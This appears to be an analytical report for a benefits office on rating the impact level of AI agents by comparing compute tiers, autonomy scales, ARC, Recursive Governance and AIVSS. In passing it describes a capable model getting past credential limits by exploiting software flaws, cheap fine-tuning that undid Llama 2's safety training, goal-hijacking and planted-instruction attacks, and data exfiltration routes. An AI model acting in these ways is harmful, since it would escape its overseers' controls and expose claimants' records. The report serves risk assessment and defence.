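| Benefits agent | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | It stops payments to 200,000 claimants |
| Calendar helper | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | None |
| Small-model agent | 7.2 × 10²³ | No | It stops payments to 200,000 claimants |

The model tier groups the calendar helper with the benefits agent and leaves out the small-model agent, which can harm claimants as much as the benefits agent can. An office that used the tier as an impact level would therefore spend its effort on the calendar helper and overlook the small-model agent. The Commission would probably still consider the small model a general-purpose one, since its indicative threshold for those is 10²³ operations, but the developer's duties would mostly concern documentation and copyright.

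Legislators and developers designed the thresholds to control what a model could contribute to a catastrophe anywhere in the world, so they have good reason to apply the same rules whether the model's next customer runs a calendar or a payment system. It would be a mistake to use the result for a different purpose, such as categorizing the impact level of a particular agent.

The office can still use the tier to judge how well the limits on its agent will hold. The inventory is based on the assumption that the agent can do only what its credentials allow. That assumption is safer for a weak model than for one that can find and exploit software flaws, because a strong enough model might get past a restriction that depends only on a server being configured correctly. The office should therefore ask the vendor whether the model has reached a cybersecurity threshold. If it has, the office should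 test the technical barriers around the agent more thoroughly and be especially reluctant to add a command shell.

### What happens when the office adds tools

Suppose a model can suggest how to attack a program but can't run the attack. If someone gives it a command shell, it can try the attack, read the error message and try again. This new ability required no further training, so the model's training computation is still 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a compute threshold doesn't reflect the change.

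Defenders of model tiers can reply that developers already take tools into account. OpenAI's framework calls for tests that use the best available scaffolding to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of a model. Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model that is dangerous only with shell access should therefore still reach the threshold, if the testers gave it that access.

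EU law also lets regulators consider a model's tools. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria that the European Commission must consider when it designates a model as having systemic risk. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". The Commission also advises developers who contest a classification to describe the tool use they expect. It could therefore put a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the stricter class partly because the model works well with tools.

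This is a good answer to the complaint that model tiers ignore tools altogether, but it works less well for the benefits office. A developer can test whether a model uses a payment tool competently, but can't know that this office lets the agent change 200,000 people's payments without approval. Designation also applies to the whole model, so if the Commission designated the small model for its skill with tools, every agent built on it would be affected, including those that only manage calendars.

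Annex XIII also uses the word "reach", but there it means how widely businesses use a model. The Commission presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The benefits agent would count as part of one customer at most, however many records it could open.

### When building on a model makes a company its provider

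Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The benefits office is a US agency using its agent in the US, so it doesn't need to worry about whether it is a provider. But if the contractor that built the agent wanted to sell it to benefits offices in Europe, the contractor would need to know whether it had also become the provider of the model.

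The contractor usually wouldn't have become a provider by adapting the model. A company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning the whole model on a billion tokens of case files would use about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. Writing instructions for the agent and connecting it to a payment system involve no training.

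If the contractor doesn't know how much computation the developer used, it can compare its fine-tuning with a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even the smaller figure is more than ten times what the contractor's fine-tuning needed.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer usually keeps the obligations for the model, and a company that builds a system on it takes on those for the system, such as the rules for high-risk uses. The main exception is when the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. A contractor that sold a system containing that model in Europe could then become responsible for the model too.

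The one-third rule spares small companies from writing safety assessments for models they barely changed, but small changes can matter a great deal. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose parameters Meta had published. The experiment used less than $200 of computing, far less than a third of what the original training used.

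If the office's agent runs on a modified copy of an open model, the original developer's test results might not apply to it. The office should ask who modified the model, how, and whether anyone has tested the safeguards since.

### A proposal to add autonomy and domain

Toh and Jain want to replace model tiers based on capability alone. Their proposal, MAIAM, has three tiers: AI for learning, AI for exploration, and full-scale frontier AI. They would assign each system, which can be a model or an agent built on one, by looking at four things:

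- capability, as shown by training computation, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities
- autonomy, on a scale from answering prompts to acquiring resources and starting other agents
- domain, with stricter treatment for areas such as defense, aviation and critical infrastructure
- usage and safety, meaning what the developer offers the system for and how safely it has behaved in tests

Each of the four indicates a tier, and the system gets the highest:

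T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage)

This is NIST's high-water mark again, with four properties of a system in place of its types of information. Toh and Jain don't give exact cutoffs, but the office might score its three agents like this:

| Agent | Capability | Autonomy | Domain | Usage and safety | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **3** |
| Calendar helper | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |
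| Small-model agent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **3** |

The proposal corrects one of the two errors. The small-model agent now gets the top tier, because Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation there. But the calendar helper, which can only suggest meeting times, also stays in the top tier because its model is still a frontier model and the highest score sets the tier. The office therefore has three agents in the top tier.

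That result makes more sense given that Toh and Jain want regulators to use the tiers to decide who may obtain a system and on what terms. The public could download first-tier systems anonymously, while only vetted organizations could use third-tier systems, with records of each user's identity and activity. Somebody might try to use the frontier model behind a calendar agent for something else. The user records might help the benefits office investigate a bad decision afterwards, but they wouldn't limit how many payments the agent could stop.

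Toh and Jain also don't test the proposal on a set of real systems or check whether different reviewers would assign the same tiers. They recommend that independent bodies assign the tiers and acknowledge that the science of evaluating models is still young.

For the office's purposes, the larger gap is that the formula has no term for permissions. If the office replaced the benefits agent's account with one that could open only the 300 files belonging to the caseworker using it, a leak could expose 300 people's records instead of 200,000. The tier would stay the same because the model, its autonomy, the domain and the declared use would not have changed.

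## Scoring the agent's tools, autonomy and reach directly

Researchers and industry groups have proposed other methods that score the agent itself, including its tools, its independence and the systems it can reach.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent's designers intend it to work without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the role that remains for the user. In the benefits office, the levels might look like this:

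| Level | User's role | Deciding whether to stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker works through the file and asks the agent for particular figures |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the caseworker can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the caseworker for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but needs approval for certain risky steps |
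| 5 | Observer | The agent stops the payment, and the caseworker can only watch |

The benefits agent is at level 4 because staff must approve payment changes over $5,000. But the smaller changes, taken alone, are at level 5 because nobody approves them. The office should record a level for each action, since a single level would hide this difference.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Their example is a research assistant that has the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy. At level 1, it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3, it writes the research plan and does most of the work, and the user comments.

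They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, even if it can run all day without supervision and so has high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An agent's autonomy level therefore can't serve as its impact level by itself.

A reviewer should also ask who the user is. Feng and colleagues count any person or AI that makes the initial request as a user, so the "approver" at level 4 could be another agent.

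Other scales use similar words and numbers differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale on which level 2 is AI as a consultant that acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a scale from A0, for agents that only observe, to A4, for agents that can delegate to others. On that scale, the benefits agent is at A3 for small payment changes and A2 for large ones. Readers of an agent's paperwork will therefore learn little from "level 3" unless the office also names the scale.

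### The Agent Risk Classification framework

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, combine Feng and colleagues' levels with twelve other scores. For each of the twelve dimensions, the reviewer chooses 1, 2 or 3. The last column shows how the benefits office might score its agent:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | A person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 3 |
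| Decision scope | One task | One function or domain | The whole organization | 2 |
| Temporal coupling (how errors build up over time) | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties | 3 |
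| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The whole organization or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Runs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated, or the most valuable | 3 |
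| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 3 |
| Data egress paths (ways for data to leave) | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools, or external paths | 3 |

The scores add up to 31, an average of 2.58. Some of them are debatable. Autonomy could be 2, because staff approve the large payments, and persistence could be 3, because the agent can read case notes it wrote months ago.

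The scores then determine one of three tiers:

- Tier 1, low: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5
- Tier 2, medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5
- Tier 3, high: any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5

The benefits agent is in the high tier, for which Liu and colleagues recommend controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. Their questionnaire also lists extra risk factors, such as handling personal information, which affect the recommended controls but not the tier.

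ARC lets the office record an agent's permission to email outside addresses, which the established methods leave out. An agent that could only draft notes from staff calendars would score 1 for data egress, but adding outside email would raise the score to 3 and put the agent in the high tier.

### Why ARC's average never decides the tier

Liu and colleagues say that averaging helps to separate the low tier from the medium one. Under the rule as they wrote it, it can't. An agent with no 3s and an average of at least 1.5 must have at least one 2, which already makes it medium. An agent with only 1s has an average of exactly 1. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level:

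tier = max(the twelve scores, the tier for the autonomy level)

Autonomy levels 1 and 2 count as low here, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Liu and colleagues let levels 3 and 4 raise only "borderline" cases to medium, but their rule has no borderline cases, because nothing lies between an agent with all 1s and an agent with a single 2. ARC therefore sets the overall level by the highest score on any dimension, like the federal high-water mark method, but uses a new set of dimensions.

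Their examples confirm this. A typical assistant that answers questions from internal documents averages 1.17, well below 1.5, but is rated medium because it scores 2 on persistence and data sensitivity. A typical decision support system averages 1.42 but is rated high because of a single 3, for regulated data. Of the seven kinds of agent they scored, four were rated high, three medium and none low.

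Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. Only one is low, 4,095 are medium, and the other 99.2% are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over the combinations, but the low tier is very narrow. An agent qualifies only if it has no memory, reads only public or non-sensitive data in one system, and waits for approval before every action.

The rule for level 5 can also give odd results. It would put Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator in the high tier even if the calculator had nothing to leak or change.

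Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that ARC is too restrictive. Their example is ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning lets developers add safeguards. This is a good argument for looking closely at any agent with a 3, but it doesn't help an office decide which agents to examine first when all of them have a 3.

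### The Recursive Governance score

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in banks and other financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

**I** is the impact, scored from 1 to 10 by the worst financial or operational harm a wrong or manipulated output could cause. Looking up information scores 1, making recommendations to a person with authority to act on them scores 5, and writing directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10.

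**A** is the agent's autonomy, rated from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 4, a person reviews only exceptions, and at 5, nobody reviews individual actions.

**T**, the tool score, is the sum of the points for each tool, up to a maximum of 20. A tool adds 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads external data, 2.5 if it can make reversible changes, and 5 if it can make irreversible changes.

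The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the highest tier here but the lowest in ARC. An office that uses both methods should write "highest" or "lowest" next to the number, because an agent labeled "Tier 3" could otherwise get either the strictest controls or the lightest.

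For the benefits agent, the seven actions in the inventory give a tool score of 15:

| Tools | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Search claimant records, read staff email and calendars, read contracts | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Open web pages | 1 |
| Write case notes | 2.5 |
| Change payment status, send email | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The payment tool counts as irreversible because Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj classify wire transfers and credit decisions that way. Autonomy is 4, since staff review only the large payments. If impact is 10, the score is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30, which puts the agent in the highest tier.

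If the office chose 9 for impact, the score would be 27.6 and the agent would drop to the middle tier. That choice is hard to make reliably, because the scale has benchmarks only at 1, 5 and 10.

### A read-only agent with 60 tools

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj include an unusual agent in their examples to show why they limit the tool score. It indexes a company's logs and documents using 60 tools, all of which only read internal data. They give it an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. The tools would add up to 30, but the limit reduces this to 20:

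R = 0.6 × (2 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 1.2 + 8 = 9.2

The agent is in the lowest tier. Simply adding the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy would have given it a score of 32, higher than the scores of three middle-tier agents, including one that values collateral.

Limiting the tool score to 20 is sensible because the number of tools is a poor measure of possible harm. But the limit also hides the difference between forty tools that read internal data and four that can send money irreversibly, since both score 20. The indexer's tool score is higher than the 13 that Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj give to an agent that executes trades.

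They also understate how much the tool score matters, claiming to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. This holds when impact times autonomy is 11 or less, because tools add at most 8 points. Closer to a cutoff, the tools can decide the tier. The agent that values collateral gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy and 3.2 from its tools, and it would be in the lowest tier without the tool points. The same is true of four of the other five middle-tier agents.

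ARC would probably put the 60-tool agent in its high tier. A reviewer who saw only "several internal systems" would score its reach as 2, but an index of a whole company's documents is likely to cross domains. Either that or any regulated data in the documents would be enough for the high tier. The two methods would then both label the agent "Tier 3", but they use that label for opposite levels of impact.

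The high rating seems more accurate if the documents are sensitive, because someone who took over the agent could read everything in them, including any passwords. The problem with the score of 9.2 is its impact value of 2, which comes from a scale that rates looking things up as nearly harmless.

This matters for the benefits office too. Suppose its agent could only read, but did so with no supervision at all. Its impact would be 1 by the benchmark for looking up information, its autonomy 5 and its tool score 2.5. Several changes to the agent affect the two methods differently:

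| Agent | ARC | Recursive Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | Tier 3 (highest) | 30.0, Tier 1 (highest) |
| Without the email tool | Tier 3 (highest) | 28.0, Tier 2 (middle) |
| Reading only | Tier 3 (highest) | 4.0, Tier 3 (lowest) |
| 60-tool indexer | Probably Tier 3 (highest) | 9.2, Tier 3 (lowest) |

The read-only agent can still leak 200,000 records through the web addresses it opens. A careful reviewer could count this as a harmful output and choose a higher impact, since the definition includes manipulated outputs. An impact of 5 would put the agent in the middle tier, but the benchmark points the reviewer towards 1.

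Removing the email tool lowers the score by two points, enough to cross a cutoff. Restricting email to staff addresses would close one route for stealing records, but it wouldn't lower the score, because nobody can unsend an internal email either. In ARC, neither change affects the tier.

### When agents depend on other agents

Under ARC, a multi-agent system takes the highest tier of any agent in it, because one agent can easily spread its effects to the rest. If the benefits agent asked the calendar helper for free hours, and the office counted the pair as one system, the calendar helper would be in the high tier. Liu and colleagues don't specify when agents that share data become one system, so the result depends on how the office groups them. They plan to cover multi-agent systems more fully in later versions.

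Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj let each agent keep its own tier and track the connections between agents separately, drawing an arrow from each agent to any agent that uses its output. When an agent fails its tests, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through others. In the benefits office, if the benefits agent failed its tests, the software would also block the fraud unit's agent, which reads the benefits agent's case notes.

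That is a useful precaution, but the score doesn't account for harm that an agent can cause through other agents that use its output. If the benefits agent could only write case notes, its tool score would include 2.5 for writing a note but nothing for the payments that the fraud agent might freeze because of that note. The reviewer would have to include those payments in the impact.

### AIVSS and other methods

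OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, scores vulnerabilities rather than whole agents. It released version 0.8 of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on March 19, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The calculation starts from a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

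AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × M) × mitigation factor

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools, memory and contact with other agents, each of which scores 0, 0.5 or 1. M ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for a flaw that attackers are already using. The mitigation factor is 1 without effective safeguards and 0.67 with strong ones. An office that wants to measure inherent impact should leave this factor at 1.

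In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker exploits a flaw to gradually change the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but F is 6.5 and M is 0.97, so the final score is 7.1, which counts as high. If F were 2, the same flaw would score 3.6, which is low. OWASP concludes that in such cases the organization should restrict the agent rather than concentrate on fixing the flaw.

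AIVSS is less suited to assigning an impact level. An agent with no known vulnerability has no score, and the scheme hardly covers an agent that misreads the eligibility rules when no attacker is involved. Read-only tools add nothing to F, much as they add little to the Recursive Governance score. OWASP suggests that a committee use the scores, along with its own judgment, to classify each agent as low, moderate or high.

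The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, is drafting tables for AIVSS that require no arithmetic. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* classifies an agent as a "copilot", "specialist" or "prime mover" according to its power to act, its openness to its surroundings and its unpredictability. An agent is a prime mover only if it has the top value on at least two of the three, whereas a rule that took the highest value would require only one.

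CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* gives the benefits agent the top value for power to act, because the agent plans its own steps and acts in live systems without a person involved. It would get the same value with read-only access. If the office rates the agent's unpredictability as middling, its category depends on its openness. The agent is a specialist if its openness is also middling, and a prime mover if the office decides that it adapts continuously to a broad environment.

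Despite its name, the agentic impact level in CERT/CC's *AIVSS* describes an agent's autonomy and influence more than the harm it could do. A separate grade, systemic impact, covers how much damage could follow from a compromise. *AIVSS* combines both grades with evidence of attacks to determine how urgently a flaw needs fixing. The systemic impact grade is closer to what the benefits office needs, but the tables are unfinished and still contain placeholder text.

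In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) work out a system's risk from the risks of its components, allowing for failures that compound. The researchers, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, used AI attackers to look for weaknesses in the company's research assistant and published records of 10,796 runs. This approach would help the benefits office find routes missing from its inventory more than it would help the office choose between moderate and high impact.

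The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, is a shorter method than ARC. Liu and colleagues describe it as scalable for enterprises, with four core risk dimensions.

### Maximum, average, weighted sum and product

The choice of formula can change which agent looks more dangerous. Suppose the office scores three agents from 1 to 3 on data sensitivity, action authority, reach and autonomy. An address finder can only look up the addresses of the 40 claimants who are hiding from violent former partners, and a person approves each search, so it scores (3, 1, 1, 1). A general office assistant scores (2, 2, 2, 2), and the benefits agent scores (3, 3, 3, 3).

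| Rule | Address finder | Office assistant | Benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted sum, with half the weight on data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Product | 3 | 16 | 81 |

A leak from the address finder could get someone killed, so only the maximum ranks the first two agents correctly. But the maximum can't distinguish the address finder from the benefits agent, which can do far more kinds of damage.

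Averaging lets low scores on harmless properties offset a high score on a dangerous one. Adding irrelevant questions can also lower the average. If the office added a fifth dimension on which the address finder scored 1, its average would fall to 1.4 even though the agent had not changed.

A weighted sum has a milder form of the same weakness, and its result depends on the weights. The address finder and the office assistant tie here only because data has half the weight. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj chose weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for their formula. They set the limit on tools for their simulation and say that a real institution would need to calibrate it with its own data.

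Multiplying scores works well when harm requires several conditions at once, as in Willison's lethal trifecta. If the office scores each of the three capabilities as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the product is 1 only when the agent has all three, which gives an attacker a complete path for stealing data. Taking the maximum instead would give 1 to an agent with just one of them.

Multiplying factors is dangerous when one of them can cause a disaster by itself. In the Recursive Governance score, an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 gets 6 points, plus at most 8 for its tools, so it always lands in the lowest tier. Even if human approval should lower a score, this formula can count that approval twice, because the benchmarks for impact also depend on whether a person confirms the agent's actions.

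A more basic problem is that most of these scores are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores for this reason. The warning also applies to sums and products of ordinal scores, including OWASP's own sum of ten factors, because there is no evidence that going from no memory to some memory adds as much harm as going from scoped tools to broad ones. Taking the highest score relies only on the order, provided that a 3 means about the same on every dimension. That is doubtful in ARC, where long-term memory and regulated data both score 3.

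The benefits office would probably do best to set each agent's level by its highest score and to use a separate yes-or-no check for dangerous combinations. It could use a weighted sum of the scores to decide which agents at the same level to examine first, since a mistake there would only change the order of the work.

### Whether the scores are reliable

Little evidence connects these scores to actual harm. Liu and colleagues scored typical configurations of seven kinds of agent, not real systems. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents and synthetic data. When they made the agent that executes trades fail its test, the software blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. This confirms that the blocking rule works as designed, but it doesn't show that agents in the highest tier cause larger losses. OWASP calls its value for strong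 safeguards provisional until organizations report how well their safeguards work.

Ghosh and colleagues have more direct evidence because they attacked a working system with and without defenses. But their experiments tested whether attacks succeeded on one assistant, so they can't show whether a grading scheme ranks different agents correctly.

It is also unclear whether two reviewers would give an agent the same score. Neither the ARC paper nor *Recursive Governance* reports a test in which people scored the same agents independently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their definitions differently.

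One of their own examples shows how easily this happens. They describe transaction agents as making purchases and payments, and their rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Yet they give the typical transaction agent a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. Its overall rating is therefore medium, while a reviewer who followed the rubric literally would rate it high.

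When the highest score sets the tier, such errors tend to push ratings up. Suppose an agent should be medium, and each of its twelve scores has an independent 5% chance of wrongly being a 3. A single wrong 3 would put the agent in the high tier, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. For the benefits agent, using the highest score makes the tier more stable, because a reviewer would have to dispute all eight of its 3s to lower the tier.

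The office can test agreement by having two people score the same 20 agents from their inventories without conferring. It should then compare how often they agree with what chance would produce. Suppose each reviewer rates 18 agents high and two medium, but they choose different agents as the exceptions. They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%, which is slightly less than the roughly 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) expected if each had rated 90% of the agents high at random. The office should also compare the scores for each dimension to find which definitions the reviewers read differently.

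## Setting a level when the methods disagree

Most of the methods treat the benefits office's agent as dangerous. They disagree more when the agency applies them to other kinds of systems. Suppose it also has to rate:

- an indexer, the read-only agent with 60 tools from *Recursive Governance*, whose documents include personnel files and contracts, and whose model is below every compute threshold
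- a coding agent that maintains the office's payment software, using a small open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and credentials for the production system, the live one that pays claimants
- a chat assistant that has no tools and runs on a frontier model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which staff use to draft public notices

The chat assistant isn't strictly an agent, because it can't call tools, but the agency still has to rate it.

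| | NIST category | High-impact under OMB's test? | Above a compute threshold? | ARC tier | Recursive Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | Moderate by calculation, arguably high | Yes, for payment changes | EU only | High | 30.0, highest tier |
| Indexer | Moderate | Probably not | No | Probably high | 9.2, lowest tier |
| Coding agent | At least moderate | Probably not | No | High | 27.4, middle tier |
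| Chat assistant | Low | No, for drafting notices | EU, California and New York | Medium | 0.6, lowest tier |

The coding agent scores 27.4 if its impact is rated 10, because it can write directly to a payment system, and its autonomy 4, because developers review only the changes that fail automated tests. Its tools add up to 8.5 points: 1 for reading code and logs, 2.5 for editing code, and 5 for a command shell. The score is 0.6 × (10 × 4) + 0.4 × 8.5 = 27.4, just below the cutoff of 28.5 for the highest tier.

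### Why the results differ

For the benefits agent, the main disagreement is that NIST's calculation gives a lower level than OMB's test and the agent scores. NIST's calculation used ratings that fit a single claimant's record, while OMB's test depends on what the agent decides and ARC includes how far a mistake could spread. No method accounts for the combination of web access, claimant records and outside email, because even ARC scores each property separately.

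The methods disagree about the indexer because some rate what an agent can read and others rate what it does. NIST's method and ARC give weight to the personnel files, but there is no decision for OMB's test to apply to, and Recursive Governance treats looking things up as nearly harmless. Every method misses a password that nobody knows is in the documents. Stine and colleagues would have the agency consider the systems that the password opens, but the agency can't do that until it finds the password, so it should search the documents for passwords before letting the agent index them.

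The compute thresholds exclude the coding agent because its model is small, even though its permissions are dangerous. Liu and colleagues sort coding assistants into four deployment models, and they expect any assistant with access to production, cloud or regulated systems to be in the high tier. The agent probably isn't high-impact under OMB's test, because it writes software and doesn't decide claims. That would change if it wrote the code that applies the income limit, since that code would govern every later decision.

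Recursive Governance puts the coding agent in the middle tier partly because it counts the command shell as one tool. If a reviewer listed the shell as two tools, one for deleting files and one for changing the database, the agent would score 29.4 and move to the highest tier without gaining any new ability.

No method grades how long the coding agent's mistakes will last. Faulty code keeps running, perhaps for years, after the office switches off the agent that wrote it. Liu and colleagues list insecure code among 20 risk factors for coding assistants, but none of the 20 affects the tier.

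The chat assistant is above every compute threshold, but none of the other methods rates it high, because they rate what it can do in this office, which is very little. ARC rates it medium only because it remembers the conversation. The same thing happens in Liu and colleagues' example of a code completion tool. Their deployment table lists low as the expected tier for such a tool, but their scoring puts it in the medium tier because it has session memory and can see confidential code.

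None of the methods accounts for how many people might rely on the same wrong answer from the assistant, either. Suppose 500 caseworkers ask it about an income limit and get last year's figure. OMB's test could apply to each decision based on that figure, but the office would have no record that the assistant was involved.

### Taking the highest result or keeping them all

The simplest way to combine the results is to take the highest. This makes some sense because an office soon notices the burden of a rating that is too high, but it may not notice a rating that is too low until somebody gets hurt. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets AI policy for federal agencies, uses this rule within its own *Inherent risk assessment*. An agency rates several categories of risk and must use the highest rating as the overall one. If reviewers are uncertain or disagree, they choose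 the higher rating.

But unlike DTA's categories, the methods in the table don't all use the same scale. Taking the highest result would put all four systems at the top level, including the chat assistant, whose only high result comes from the compute used to train its model. Stine and colleagues warn that over-protecting a system wastes security resources, and that such mistakes compound across an organization. The agency should at least leave out the compute thresholds, because they don't measure harm from a particular deployment. The chat assistant would then be medium, and the other three would still be high.

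Another option is to keep the results separate, because each has its own consequences. The NIST category determines the security baseline, OMB's test determines whether the minimum practices apply, and the model tier determines which documents the office requests from the vendor. A federal agency has to keep the first two separate anyway. The drawback is that the official who approves the agent needs one answer, and a manager in a hurry may quote whichever result is lowest.

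The benefits office can record every result, then set one internal level that determines who must approve the agent and how closely someone checks it. The internal level should be the highest of the NIST category (after any adjustment), OMB's test and the agent scores, unless the office gives a written reason for choosing a lower one. For example, an office could choose a lower level for its indexer if it could show that the indexer's documents contain no regulated data or passwords. The benefits office has no such reason for its benefits agent, so the agent's level is high. The office should also raise the agent's NIST category to high, which it left undecided when it calculated the category, because the agent can stop most payments by itself.

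### Rating each action

An agent that is high overall may still do mostly harmless work. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the software company Dayos rated the work of its own IT support agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

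| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status inquiries | Resolve the request with the person who made it; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes | Nothing |

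Rating actions lets people concentrate on the requests where a mistake would matter. At Dayos, engineers approve fixes for 30% of requests and handle another 10% themselves. But these percentages don't measure harm, and some of the ratings are debatable. A rating should depend on whether anyone can undo the harm, and Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again in a minute, but the impostor may already have copied the account's email.

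Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also has different approval rules for different actions. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. These defaults reduce interruptions, but a reviewer shouldn't count a permanent permission as approval of each action. Reading files without approval is also riskier for an agent that can send data out.

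The main objection to replacing an agent's level with action ratings is that all the actions share a model, so a planted instruction can carry over from a low-rated action to a high-rated one. The office should therefore use action ratings to decide where to put approvals and limits, and keep the high level for the agent as a whole. Part of the agent's work can be given a lower level only if it is actually separated from the rest.

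### Splitting the benefits agent

The office could move the payment credential from the agent to a separate component. The case agent would still read files and write notes. To change a payment, it would submit a form with a claimant number, the proposed status and a reason chosen from a fixed list.

The payment component would be ordinary software with no language model. It would look up the claimant's income in the original records, apply the eligibility rule, and reject any proposal that didn't fit. It would make at most 50 changes a day without staff approval, and it would send staff every change over $5,000 and every case where the rule requires judgment.

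| | Original agent | Case agent | Payment component |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST category | High | Moderate | High |
| OMB's test | High-impact for payment changes | High-impact for payment proposals | Part of the same high-impact use |
| ARC tier | High | High | Doesn't apply, because it isn't an agent |
| Recursive Governance | 30.0, highest tier | 17.0, middle tier | Doesn't apply |

The case agent's NIST category is moderate because the argument for raising it to high depended on the power to stop most payments. The high baseline now applies to a small program that does one job, and the case agent needs only the moderate baseline.

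Even with the split, the agent's proposal is a principal basis for the payment change under OMB's test, so the office would have to assess the whole chain as a single high-impact use.

The score of 17.0 assumes an impact of 5, an autonomy of 4 and a tool score of 12.5, since a reversible tool for submitting proposals replaces the irreversible payment tool. An impact of 5 is meant for recommendations to a person, so using it here assumes that the component's checks are about as good as a person's. The office would have to test that assumption.

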